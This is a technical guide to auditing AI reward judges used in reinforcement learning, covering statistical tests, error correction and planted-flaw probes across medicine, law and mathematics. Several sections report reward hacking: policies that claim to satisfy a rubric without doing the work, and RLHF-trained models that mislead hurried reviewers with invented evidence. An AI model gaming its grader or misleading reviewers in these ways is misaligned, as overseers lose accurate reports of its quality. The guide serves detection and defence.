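Over the 50 answers, the judge won 36, 34 and 37 times against the three experts. A statistical test checks whether each result could be due to chance, with a correction for running three tests. The judge passes if it significantly beats at least half of the experts. It beat all three, with the optional tolerance in its favour set to zero by Fan and colleagues.

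Passing this test is good evidence that the judge can replace one of these experts in scoring similar answers, but it doesn't establish that the judge would make a good reward. The test is stricter than a correlation, because a judge that ranks answers perfectly but scores them all three points too high would do badly on it.

#### Why a judge can pass and still be a poor reward

The example above shows that a judge can win by choosing a score in the middle. The extreme case is a judge that gives every answer the average score. If the experts are equally reliable and their errors are independent and normally distributed, this judge wins more than half of the comparisons whenever the correlation between the experts' scores is below 0.5. The *LEXAM* experts' scores had an average correlation of 0.70, so this effect can't explain the result there. But agreement among the psychiatrists studied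 by Jafari and colleagues was low enough for a constant score to beat them. A constant score is useless as a reward because the policy learns nothing from ties.

The test also counts wins without accounting for the size of the losses. A judge can pass by being slightly closer than the expert on 36 answers even if it overrates the other 14 by six points, and training would then reinforce those 14.

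The 50 answers were drawn at random from the benchmark, so they can't show whether the judge correctly ranks several answers to the same question. They also came from models that hadn't trained against this judge. Matching one expert is a high standard for marking exams but not for training, because a policy can learn to exploit any consistent mistake its grader makes, even if the grader is a human expert. If one lawyer graded every answer and always missed expired limitation periods, training wouldn't reward the policy for checking them.

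Taking the lowest of three models' scores offers some protection, since a bad answer gets a high score only if all three rate it highly. Fan and colleagues found that this method consistently brought the judge closer to the experts. It helps less if the models miss the same flaws.

An auditor can make the test more relevant by running it on optimized outputs, including several answers to each prompt, and reporting the largest overratings alongside the number of wins.

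### Where judges differed from specialists

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, June 2026) found much less agreement. In the study, 149 US physicians compared pairs of AI answers to questions from their own specialties. Most of the questions were ones doctors had asked on OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians. The answers came from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, and the physicians didn't know which system had written which. The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs, also with the systems' names hidden.

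Feng and colleagues ranked the four systems by each judge's preferences and by the physicians'. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Tau ranges from −1 to 1.

| Judge | Average Kendall's tau with the physicians |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27 |
| All three combined | −0.07 |
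| GPT-5.5 | −0.20 |

The judges generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but disagreed about the rest. GPT-5.5 rated its own answers highly for accuracy, while the physicians ranked them last. Combining the judges gave a worse result than using either of the two best judges alone.

These correlations are less precise than they look. Four systems make only six pairs, so reversing one pair changes a tau by 0.33. The physicians' ranking is also open to question. GPT-5.5's answers were shorter in 83% of its comparisons, and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate. OpenEvidence recruited the physicians and ran the survey, and they preferred its answers, though this preference held among physicians who didn't use OpenEvidence. The judges had no rubric, and a good one would probably have helped. Still, the study gives developers little reason to assume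 that a capable model, or a group of them, will share specialists' preferences.

#### Separating a surplus from uneven errors

In mathematics, the olympiad study by Ospanov and colleagues shows the direction of the errors as well as their size. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, three of four judges gave too many points on average, out of a possible 7. The study also reports the root mean square error, a typical error size that gives extra weight to large mistakes. These two figures are enough to separate the constant part of the error from the uneven part:

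$$\text{spread} = \sqrt{\text{RMSE}^2 - \text{average surplus}^2}$$

| Grader | Average surplus | RMSE | Spread without the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.69 | 2.28 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +1.35 | 2.50 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.73 | 3.37 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | +2.24 | 3.29 | 2.4 |
| One expert against the other | ±0.08 | 1.09 | 1.1 |

GRPO cancels any constant added to every score, so Kimi's extra 2.24 points would matter little if every proof received them. The errors left after removing this surplus are a bigger concern, and are about two to three times as large as the differences between the experts. Some of that spread would also cancel in training, because a judge may be equally generous to every proof of one problem and equally strict with every proof of another. These figures are rough because they come from 48 solutions to only six problems.

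Grading each proof 16 times and taking the most common grade reduced Kimi's surplus only from 2.24 to 2.15, which suggests that the surplus comes from bias rather than noise.

### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

A developer usually also wants to know what share of the policy's answers are good. The judge's pass rate is a poor estimate of this when the judge passes many bad answers, as the AI judges in QEDBench did. If the panel has measured the judge's error rates, the auditor can correct the pass rate for them.

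The judge's passes are a mixture of good answers that it recognises and bad answers that it misses:

$$q = \pi s + (1-\pi) f$$

Here $q$ is the judge's pass rate, $\pi$ is the true share of good answers, $s$ is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and $f$ is the false positive rate. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

Epidemiologists use the same formula, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

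Suppose the judge passes 95% of good answers throughout training. Before training, it passes 62% of all answers and 10% of the bad ones. Later, it passes 80% of all answers and 50% of the bad ones.

| | Calculation | Estimated share of good answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | (0.62 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) | 61% |
| Later, with the current false positive rate | (0.80 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50) | 67% |
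| Later, with the old false positive rate | (0.80 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) | 82% |

The judge's pass rate rose by 18 points, but the true rate rose by only 5 or 6. Correcting the judge's 80% with the old false positive rate gives 82%, which is even further from the true rate. An auditor who measures the judge's errors only before training and applies that correction at every later checkpoint will therefore report progress that didn't happen.

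The formula sometimes gives an impossible result, which shows that the error rates are out of date. If the judge later passed 97% of answers, the old rates would give a true rate of 102%. But badly outdated rates can also give a believable result, such as the 82%.

The correction also increases uncertainty, because it divides by the difference between $s$ and $f$, which shrinks as the judge gets worse. Suppose the panel grades 300 random answers at the later checkpoint and finds 200 good and 100 bad, while the judge alone grades another 10,000. The corrected estimate has a margin of about ±9 points. If the auditor ignored the judge and reported the panel's pass rate, the margin would be ±5.3 points.

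### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same grades. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as a general way to combine a small set of trusted labels with a large set of machine predictions. In an audit, the basic estimator is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(Y_k - J_k\right)$$

The left-hand sum is the average of the judge's verdicts $J$ (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) on the $N$ answers that only the judge has graded. The right-hand sum corrects that average by the average difference between the panel's verdict $Y$ and the judge's on the $n$ answers that both have graded.

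At the later checkpoint, the 300 answers that both graded might divide as follows:

| | Panel passes | Panel fails |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 190 | 50 |
| Judge fails | 10 | 50 |

Of the 300 responses that both graded, the judge passes 240 and the panel passes 200, so the panel's pass rate is 40/300, or 13.3 percentage points, lower. The judge passes 80% of the other 10,000, so the panel's estimated pass rate on those is 80 − 13.3 = 66.7%.

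The judge's average is very precise because it covers 10,000 answers, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the correction. Its variance is

$$\frac{1}{300}\left[\frac{50+10}{300} - \left(\frac{40}{300}\right)^2\right] \approx 0.00061$$

Adding the small variance of the judge's average gives a standard error of 2.5 points and a margin of ±4.9.

How much the judge's grades help depends on how often the judge agrees with the panel:

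| | Margin from 300 panel grades alone | Margin with the judge's grades added | Panel grades needed for the same margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | ±5.5 points | ±3.1 points | about 930 |
| Later | ±5.3 points | ±4.9 points | about 360 |

Before training, the judge's grades are as useful as more than 600 extra panel grades. Later, they are as useful as about 60. A developer who cuts the panel's workload because the method worked well at the first checkpoint will have too few panel grades when the judge gets worse.

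If the judge is very poor, the basic estimator can be less precise than the panel's grades alone. A later version of the method multiplies both uses of the judge's verdicts by a weight, usually between 0 and 1. A weight of 0 removes the judge's verdicts from the estimate, and a weight of 1 gives the basic estimator. The auditor can calculate the best weight from the grades. In the later example, the best weight is about 0.6, which reduces the margin from ±4.9 to ±4.5.

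The method works even if the judge is inaccurate, but the answers the panel grades have to be a random sample of the answers being measured. If the auditor sampled some strata more heavily, both averages need the appropriate weights. The graded answers also have to come from the current checkpoint. Before training, the average difference was only about −1 point, and applying that to the later pass rate would give 79%. The estimator treats the panel's verdicts as the truth, so any errors in them remain in the result.

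The same formula works for rubric scores if the auditor uses them in place of passes and fails. It can also estimate the change in quality between two checkpoints if the panel has graded a sample from each. If the sample includes several answers to one prompt, the auditor should again find the margin by resampling whole prompts.

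## Testing the judge with answers built to expose its blind spots

If a flaw appears in one answer in 1,000, a random sample of 300 answers has a 74% chance of containing none. Yet it would appear about 320 times in a pass that produces 320,000 answers, which gives the policy many chances to learn that the judge overlooks it. Sampling also can't catch a flaw that the policy hasn't produced yet. Specialists therefore write probe answers that each contain a known flaw, and the auditor checks whether the judge's score falls.

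### Which flaws to plant

The audit plan already lists the errors that could do most harm, and those come first. Published tests suggest some other kinds:

| Kind of flaw | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Altered fact | A dose is ten times too high |
| Omission | The answer leaves out when to go to hospital |
| Unsupported source | A real judgment doesn't decide the point cited |
| Circular step | A proof assumes its own conclusion |
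| Announced content | The answer mentions a calculation that it doesn't contain |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue and the answer accepts it |

A judge can be good at detecting one kind of fault and poor at detecting another. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested six judges on records of AI agents working in a simulated hospital system. Each of 416 records contained one planted fault. On a scale where 0 means the judge can't tell faulty records from correct ones and 1 is perfect, judges that saw the full record averaged 0.83 or more for wrong patients, doses, units and codes, but only 0.45 when the agent misreported a value.

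Omissions are even harder for a judge to catch because they leave no text to flag. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, judges compared clinical notes with transcripts of the consultations. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, they scored 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content but 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Omissions are also hard to create for a test because notes repeat facts. Only 71 of 126 attempts to completely remove a fact passed the study's checks. The others failed mostly because the fact remained elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

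### Building a matched pair

A probe works best as one half of a pair, with a sound version and a flawed version that differ in one respect.

1. The auditor picks an answer that the panel has passed, preferably one by the current policy, so that it resembles what the judge sees in training.
2. A specialist inserts one consequential error and records what changed and what harm it could do.
3. A second specialist reads both versions in random order, without knowing which is the altered one, and says which is worse and whether the difference matters. If this specialist doesn't pick the altered version, the auditor rewrites or drops the pair.
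4. The auditor checks that the two versions match in length, layout and tone.
5. The judge scores each version separately, several times, with the instructions and context it has in training.

An AI model can draft the errors, as in the study of medical rubrics by Farrow and colleagues, but specialists have to check them. In that study, the two reviewers of each pair agreed on only 22% of pairs with fabricated evidence, so an auditor should expect to discard many such pairs. Farrow and colleagues also didn't verify that the original answers were sound. If the original contains a serious error, a tie between the versions is hard to interpret.

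In mathematics, Ospanov and colleagues chose which points on the marking scheme a proof should lose, then damaged the part of the proof that earns them. An auditor who does this knows how far the judge's score should fall.

The test also needs a sound version of each flawed answer, because a judge that objects to everything will catch every planted error. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) tested 15 open models on pairs of clinical notes that differed by one sentence. Random guessing gets both notes in a pair right 25% of the time, and 13 of the models did worse. The weakest, Gemma 3-4B, caught 94.2% of the errors but accepted only 7.2% of the correct notes. An auditor who tested only the flawed notes would have ranked it first. The study measured error detection rather than reward judging, and many of the models were small.

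The auditor should also include some harmless edits, such as reordered items, to check that the judge isn't reacting to the editing itself. A third version can keep the error and add persuasive presentation, to test whether style can hide the error. The score difference between this version and the plain flawed one measures the effect of the presentation. *FormalRewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models on formal proofs, includes wrong proofs with comments that defend the mistake and others that are long and elaborate.

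A judge with medical training still needs these tests. In Zhang and Beheshti's study, MedGemma 27B, a medical version of Gemma 3 27B, got both notes right more than twice as often as the general model. In Ghafouri's study, it did worse than the general model and was the only judge to miss any tenfold overdoses, accepting four of the nine.

### One pair in each field

#### Medicine

Farrow and colleagues used a pair of answers to a parent's question about a child's ear infection. The sound answer suggests a pain and fever medicine such as acetaminophen or ibuprofen. The altered one suggests aspirin, which can cause a rare but dangerous illness called Reye's syndrome in children. Both reviewers judged that the change could affect the child's treatment.

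If the two versions tie, a specialist can mark the aspirin answer on the same rubric to find out whether the judge or the rubric is at fault.

#### Law

In an invented example, a memo tells a landlord to serve written notice before suing, and cites an appeals court decision that requires it. The specialist replaces that decision with another real one that applies the same statute but deals only with how to calculate damages. The advice is still correct, but the cited decision no longer supports it. The second lawyer has to read both decisions to confirm this.

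A judge that sees only the memo can detect the change only if it can recall the case. Ghafouri's judges had a similar problem with misreported values. Their discrimination on those faults rose by 0.64 when they could also see the data the hospital system had returned. If a judge fails the legal probe, the auditor should therefore repeat the probe with the text of the decision attached. If the judge then detects the flaw, giving it the sources during training may be enough.

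#### Mathematics

The usual proof that √2 is irrational needs to show that if $p^2$ is even, then $p$ is even. One sound way to do this is to suppose that $p$ is odd, so $p = 2k+1$ for some integer $k$. Then $p^2 = 2(2k^2+2k)+1$, which is odd, so an even $p^2$ requires an even $p$.

The altered step starts from $p^2 = 2m$ and writes $p = 2k$. Then $4k^2 = 2m$, so $m = 2k^2$, and the step concludes that $p$ is even. But writing $p = 2k$ already assumes that $p$ is even. The algebra is correct, the theorem is true, and every later line follows, so a judge can catch the error only by noticing this assumption. The second mathematician should confirm that the proof is elementary enough that this step needs an argument, since an advanced paper could state the fact without one.

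### A detection rate from 40 pairs

Suppose specialists write 40 pairs about missed contraindications. If a pair takes 20 minutes to write and ten to check, the work takes 20 hours and costs about $4,000 at the earlier assumed rate of $200 an hour. The judge's average scores give these results:

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Flawed version scores lower | 28 |
| Both versions score the same | 9 |
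| Flawed version scores higher | 3 |

The detection rate is 28/40, or 70%. For a sample this small, the Wilson interval is more reliable than the simple ±1.96 standard errors:

$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.70$, $n = 40$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% confidence interval runs from 55% to 82%. The judge clearly misses some contraindications, but it could be missing anywhere from about one in five to nearly half.

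A judge that gave random scores would also "detect" about half of the flaws, so the auditor should subtract the pairs in which the flawed version scored higher. Random scoring would then give about zero, while this judge gets (28 − 3)/40, or 0.63, with an interval from 0.43 to 0.82. Ghafouri's discrimination scale uses the same subtraction but counts the judge's warnings instead of comparing scores.

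A developer who needs the judge's catch rate for one kind of flaw should use all 40 pairs to test it. If the pairs were split evenly among four kinds and the judge caught seven of the ten contraindications, the interval for that catch rate would run from 40% to 89%. Even if the judge caught all 40 flaws of one kind, its true miss rate could be about 7%.

If the judge explains its scores, the auditor should read the explanations for the 12 failures. Ghafouri reviewed 40 verdicts that wrongly called a record safe. In nine, the judge's explanation mentioned that the reported value contradicted the hospital data, but the judge passed the record anyway. A judge that identifies an error without penalising it may need clearer instructions, while one that misses the error may need more information or a more capable model.

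### Correct answers by an unusual route

A judge can also be too severe. In the 2026 study *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, an oncologist reviewed all 78 answers that an automatic grader had marked wrong. Fifteen were correct, and another 15 had clinically unimportant errors.

To test whether the judge is too harsh, a specialist writes a correct answer that uses an unusual approach, and a second specialist confirms that it is sound. A medical answer might follow an equally valid guideline from another country. A legal answer might reach the right result through contract law when most lawyers would use negligence, and a proof might use a counting argument when the reference solution uses induction. The auditor pairs each unusual answer with a conventional one of similar length and quality, and checks whether the judge scores the unusual one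 lower.

Asking for a proof of a false statement is a good way to test whether a judge penalizes correct answers or rewards wrong ones. Gonzalez and colleagues describe a problem that asked for a proof of an "if and only if" statement that was false in one direction. Some AI models spotted this and gave a counterexample, but the AI judges marked them down for not following the instructions. On another false statement, human graders gave the attempted proofs 0, while the AI judges rewarded invented arguments.

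*BrokenMath* (2025) offers material for more such tests. It contains 504 competition problems that were altered into plausible but false theorems and checked by experts. For each theorem, a mathematician can write a correct refutation and a fluent false proof, and a good judge should score the refutation higher.

Specialists also have to agree on how strict to be. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that AI-written proofs often broke the rules in the prompt but were arguably correct in spirit. If the specialists can't agree on whether such a proof should pass, the proof isn't a fair test of the judge.

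### Policies that only claim to meet the rubric

*OPD Before RL* (October 2026) shows how much reward a policy can earn by describing an answer it hasn't given. Wang, Shi and colleagues first trained a policy to imitate answers from a larger model that had seen the rubrics and been told to maximise the score. They then trained the policy on science questions, with Qwen3-32B as the reward judge.

By step 600, a keyword search flagged 3,082 of 4,096 answers for claiming to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. On one prompt that asked for a physics derivation, an answer that only claimed to include the derivation scored 1.00, while an answer with actual formulas, written by a policy trained another way, scored 0.65.

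The researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, but told it to ignore such claims and quote the text that met each criterion. The average score of all 4,096 answers fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Removing credit where a quotation was missing or empty lowered the average further, to 0.40. The other answers kept their original scores, so the regrading alone must have lowered the flagged answers' scores by about 0.54 on average.

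No specialist graded these answers, so 0.42 isn't a measure of their true quality, and the new instructions may have been too strict. But the size of the drop suggests that Qwen3-32B could recognise much of the empty content when instructed to look for it. Testing the judge before training with a few answers that claimed to have given a derivation but left it out would probably have exposed the weakness while it was still easy to fix.

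In a second run, without the instruction to maximise the score, the policy learned to write outlines that listed what an answer should discuss. Regrading lowered the average from 0.68 to 0.36.

Matched pairs alone can understate this problem. If a policy can't yet do the derivation, its realistic alternative to an empty claim is an honest attempt with gaps. If the judge scores the claim above that attempt, training will favour the claim, even if a complete derivation would score higher still. The auditor should therefore also compare each shortcut with an incomplete but honest answer.

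### Repairing the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, automated the search for weaknesses in rubrics. Their system, RubricArmor, released in October, uses AI agents to attack and repair each rubric before training begins:

1. An attacker writes an answer intended to meet every criterion while failing the task.
2. A verifier grades the answer on the rubric.
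3. If it gets full marks, a quality judge that sees neither the rubric nor the score decides whether the defect is real and serious.
4. A repair agent revises the rubric.
5. The system keeps the revision only if the flawed answer now loses marks and a review agent approves the new criteria.

For example, a rubric checks whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks, so the repaired rubric also checks the location. The process runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted change.

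The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Averaged over nine test sets, the original rubrics favoured the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 77.1% for the repaired rubrics and 74.0% for the best rival method. When the attacker described possible defects without writing the flawed answers, accuracy was 71.7%. This is a good reason for specialists to write complete flawed answers instead of just listing what might go wrong.

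Training with the repaired rubrics also gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures across three small policies, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. On difficult HealthBench conversations, the average score of a 7-billion-parameter policy rose from 28.9 to 32.2, compared with 30.8 for the best rival method.

RubricArmor's main weakness in specialist fields is that AI agents decide which defects are real. In the experiments, these agents all ran on the same model, so a medical error that the model couldn't recognise would never lead to a repair. A developer can reduce the problem by replacing the quality judge with a physician, at least for prompts where an error could injure someone. RubricArmor also can't correct a judge that misreads a good rubric.

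Fixing a judge's blind spots can make it too strict, so the auditor should retest it afterwards on the sound and unusual answers. When Farrow and colleagues added criteria aimed at known types of error, the grader caught 90.6% of fabricated evidence but often flagged real studies as fabricated.

### What a failed probe means for training

A probe can show that the judge has a weakness and measure how often the judge accepts the flaw. It doesn't measure how often the policy writes that flaw during training, which the exposure formula of Lyu and colleagues also includes.

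The number of errors a judge overlooks depends partly on how often the policy makes them, which auditors can learn only from the policy's own outputs. If a judge fails to penalise 30% of missed contraindications, then in a pass of 320,000 answers it overlooks about ten when the policy makes the error once in 10,000 answers, and about 960 when the policy makes it once in 100.

The judge's warnings are also less likely to be correct when errors are rare. Half of the answers in a set of matched pairs are flawed, but the share in training may be tiny. Ghafouri calculated that if 1% of records were faulty, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be correct, compared with 63% if 5% were faulty.

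Not every flaw the judge overlooks will spread, because giving a flawed answer the same score as a sound one doesn't reward the flaw. The policy is more likely to learn a flaw that raises the score or lets it skip something difficult, such as a derivation. If the developer can't fix everything, those flaws should come first.

### Whether planted errors resemble learned ones

In probes, specialists plant tidy, isolated errors in good answers, and these may not resemble the errors a policy learns to make. Farrow and colleagues acknowledge that their inserted errors are less representative than natural ones. Training also favours errors that the judge misses, because the policy learns whatever the judge rewards. A judge that catches 90% of planted errors may therefore catch far fewer of those in a trained policy's answers.

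Some benchmarks use natural errors for this reason. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* includes proofs by AI models because its artificially damaged proofs covered too narrow a range of mistakes. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses 16 AI-written research proofs, and two or three mathematicians refereed each one. Thirteen of the proofs were flawed, with 24 errors in total. But these proofs don't show what a policy would learn from a particular judge.

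Searching the policy's own high-scoring answers is a better response to the objection. At each checkpoint, specialists read perhaps 100 of the answers with the highest scores, or the largest recent rise in score, and look for anything that earned undeserved credit. Liu and colleagues found their policy's trick by reading 100 answers, after strong AI judges had missed it. The sample isn't random, so these results don't belong in the estimate of the error rate.

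Auditors can turn each discovery into a new pair. One specialist corrects only the flaw in an answer that the judge scored highly, and a second specialist confirms that the new version is better. If the judge scores the corrected version no higher, it has failed to penalize an error that the policy actually makes. The auditor can then measure how often the same flaw appears at earlier checkpoints and add the pair to the probes for the next audit.

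## What an audit result justifies and what to do when the judge fails

An audit of a few hundred answers can show that the judge agreed with the panel on those answers. Developers usually want to conclude more, and each larger claim needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The judge matched the panel on these answers | Blind panel grades of the same answers |
| The judge's error rate at this checkpoint lies in this range | A random sample from the checkpoint, weighted where necessary, and an interval |
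| The policy has really improved | The panel's comparison of answers from before and after training |
| Training may continue | Error rates within the plan's limits, panel-graded quality that isn't falling, and a date for the next audit |
| The model is fit for use | Tests with the people who will use it, including what happens to them afterwards |

### Why one claim doesn't establish the next

*ParaAgent* (2026), a study of AI agents that use software tools, compared its reward judge with human labels on 100 "gold" records of agents' work. The judge agreed with 89% of the human labels for quality, 83% for faithfulness and 81% for usefulness. These figures support a much smaller claim than the study's conclusion that the judge provides a reliable reward for training. With 100 records, the true rate of agreement on usefulness could be anywhere from 72% to 87%, and agreement on gold records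 is weak evidence that the judge will accurately score what a policy writes after hundreds of updates.

*BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests whether AI agents take planted shortcuts, interprets its audit more carefully. Its two AI judges agreed with each other on 93.6% of runs, but each matched the human label in only 19 of the 25 cases where everyone gave a clear verdict. The paper describes the comparison with human labels as a targeted audit of disagreements, not an unbiased estimate of the judges' accuracy.

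Measuring the judge's error rate accurately doesn't show that the policy has improved. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, answer quality fell even under the more accurate judge. High scores from a second AI judge don't prove improvement either, since the policy that Liu and colleagues examined got them by using a trick.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) offers better evidence than most. It compared its judge's verdicts with people's on 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. The judge and the people agreed on 95% of the later answers, and the paper concludes that the policy's gain wasn't due to reward hacking. Whether that follows depends on the size of the gain. If the judge marked a wrong answer correct in all five disagreements, it overstated the trained policy's accuracy by 5 points. That would matter little for a 20-point gain, but it could account for all of a 4-point gain.

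For *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), three researchers rated how harmful 150 answers were without seeing the judge's scores. The judge ranked the answers about as the researchers did, but it seemed to score some kinds of answer as less harmful than they did. The study therefore uses the judge only to track relative changes during training, not to measure absolute levels. Even this use assumes that the judge's leniency stays constant while the policy changes, which only repeated audits can show.

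A real gain doesn't guarantee that more training will help. In the medical run in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang et al.), an audit at step 240 would have found a real gain just before it began to shrink.

Permission to continue training is also not approval for use. A developer may reasonably keep training a policy that gives a wrong dose in 3% of answers if that figure is falling, but nobody should offer it to patients. Even a policy whose answers all satisfy the panel can fail in use, because patients leave out symptoms, misread advice and ask questions unlike the training prompts.

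### No serious errors in 300 answers

Suppose the panel reads 300 random answers and finds no serious errors. If a share $p$ of all answers contain one, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with it is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 1%, or 10,000 serious errors in a million answers. Dividing 3 by the number of answers approximates this upper limit. The table is based on an assumed ten minutes per answer for each of two graders, at $200 an hour.

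| Random answers without a serious error | Highest likely rate | Errors in a million answers | Grading time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 100 hours | $20,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000 hours | $200,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 10,000 hours | $2 million |

Few developers will pay for the audit in the last row, so random sampling alone can't rule out rare, serious errors. It helps to sample only the answers where a particular error can occur. Suppose 2% of answers give a dose for a child, and the panel finds no wrong doses in a random sample of 300 of them. Then at most about 1% of those answers give a wrong dose. That is 0.02% of all answers, or 200 in a million, for the same $20,000. This calculation is valid only if the auditor has correctly identified every answer that gives a dose for a child. Probes can add evidence about how the judge would respond to errors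 the policy hasn't made yet.

All these limits hold only if the panel recognises every serious error it reads. If it recognises only 70% of them and finds none in 300 answers, the true rate could still be up to about 1.4%.

### What a careful panel can still miss

Specialists can all make the same mistake. In the 1980s, many physicians gave heart-attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, until a large trial found in 1989 that two of the drugs increased deaths. A panel of cardiologists from 1985 might have unanimously approved an answer that recommended them. Adding cardiologists wouldn't have helped, because their errors weren't independent. An auditor can reduce the risk by asking panelists to cite evidence for important verdicts and by recruiting from more than one country or school of thought.

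Panelists also judge a text without seeing what happens when someone acts on it. A physician can say whether advice is reasonable but not whether the patient would have recovered, and a lawyer can't be sure how a court would rule. The auditor can include some past cases with known outcomes, as the Korean study of court decisions did. Outcomes are imperfect evidence too, because good advice is sometimes followed by a bad result.

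Some work is too difficult to check in the time available. A mathematician with 20 minutes may find no mistake in a 30-page proof and still have little reason to believe the proof is correct. The form should let graders distinguish "I checked this and it is correct" from "I found no error", and the auditor should report the two separately.

#### Answers that persuade

Training can make wrong answers harder to recognise. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment on this. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people prefer, usually using a second model that imitates their preferences. The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write computer programs. For the programs, they used an automatic test in place of human approval.

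Reviewers then had three minutes to check each story answer and ten minutes to check each program. Training raised the share of outputs they approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the experiment, but barely raised the share that were correct. In one of the story experiments, reviewers approved 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% after it. In programming, the share of wrong programs they approved rose by 18.3 points. The trained models invented supporting evidence and wrote less readable programs that passed the simple tests reviewers tended to try.

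In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and reported serious flaws. The model that assigned the rewards in the story experiments never saw the story, so it could only reward answers for sounding right. The policy saw only a short extract, which they estimated lacked the information needed to answer about 86% to 88% of questions. The original researchers replied that limited information was part of the design.

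Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two story experiments with a newer model and gave both models the full story. The policy's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and there was no sign of reward hacking. When they shortened the stories again, the newer model learned very little, but it didn't show the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation. They didn't repeat the human reviews, and they accept that training on human approval can give models an incentive to mislead.

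The size of the original effect is therefore a poor guide to other training runs, and the reviewers weren't specialists. But persuasive wrong answers did fool hurried reviewers, regardless of how the models learned to write them, and a panel that grades on a schedule may be fooled too.

To test for this at each checkpoint, an auditor can have a specialist who hasn't seen the earlier grades spend an hour on each of 40 random answers that the panel passed in ten minutes. This costs about $8,000. If the specialist rejects 2 of the 40 at the first checkpoint and 10 at a later one, the panel's approvals have become much less reliable, and its grades make both the policy and the judge look better than they are.

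### Why a more accurate judge may be a worse teacher

Replacing a failing judge with a more accurate one doesn't always produce a better policy. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (September 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues compared having a judge mark each criterion true or false with having it rate each criterion from 0 to 10. They trained two small policies on medical and science questions with each format, using a weaker and a stronger judge.

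| | Comparisons in which ratings trained the better policy | Settings in which ratings were more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker judge (Qwen2.5-3B) | 3 of 8 | 3 of 4 |
| Stronger judge (GPT-OSS-20B) | 7 of 8 | 0 of 4 |

With the stronger judge, ratings were less accurate but usually trained a better policy. With the weaker one, they were usually more accurate but trained a worse policy more often than not. An auditor who compared only accuracy would probably have chosen the wrong format with either judge.

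Ties are a likely reason for the stronger judge's result. Suppose four answers explain a treatment with increasing clarity, but none fully meets the criterion. A true-or-false judge marks all four as false, so the criterion contributes nothing to the advantages. If the judge instead rates them 1, 3, 5 and 7, training can favor the answer that came closest. Ratings reduced ties in all eight settings.

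Most of the gains were small. On HealthBench, for example, the policies trained with the stronger judge's ratings scored 0.164 and 0.269, compared with 0.158 and 0.261 for those trained with true-or-false judgments. The marks treated as correct came from three AI models, not specialists, and one of those models also graded the finished policies. The result is a good reason not to choose a judge on accuracy alone, but it doesn't show that ratings are generally better.

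Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show mathematically why accuracy, the share of answer pairs that the judge puts in the right order, isn't enough. A judge can order every pair correctly and still give all the answers nearly the same score. They proved a lower limit on the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount, and this limit grows in proportion to $\text{variance}^{-1/3}$ as the variance of the scores shrinks. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the limit is ten times higher. In a simplified model of training, they also proved that a perfectly accurate judge can teach more slowly than a very inaccurate one. The variance depends on which answers the policy writes, so a good judge for one policy may be a poor one for another.

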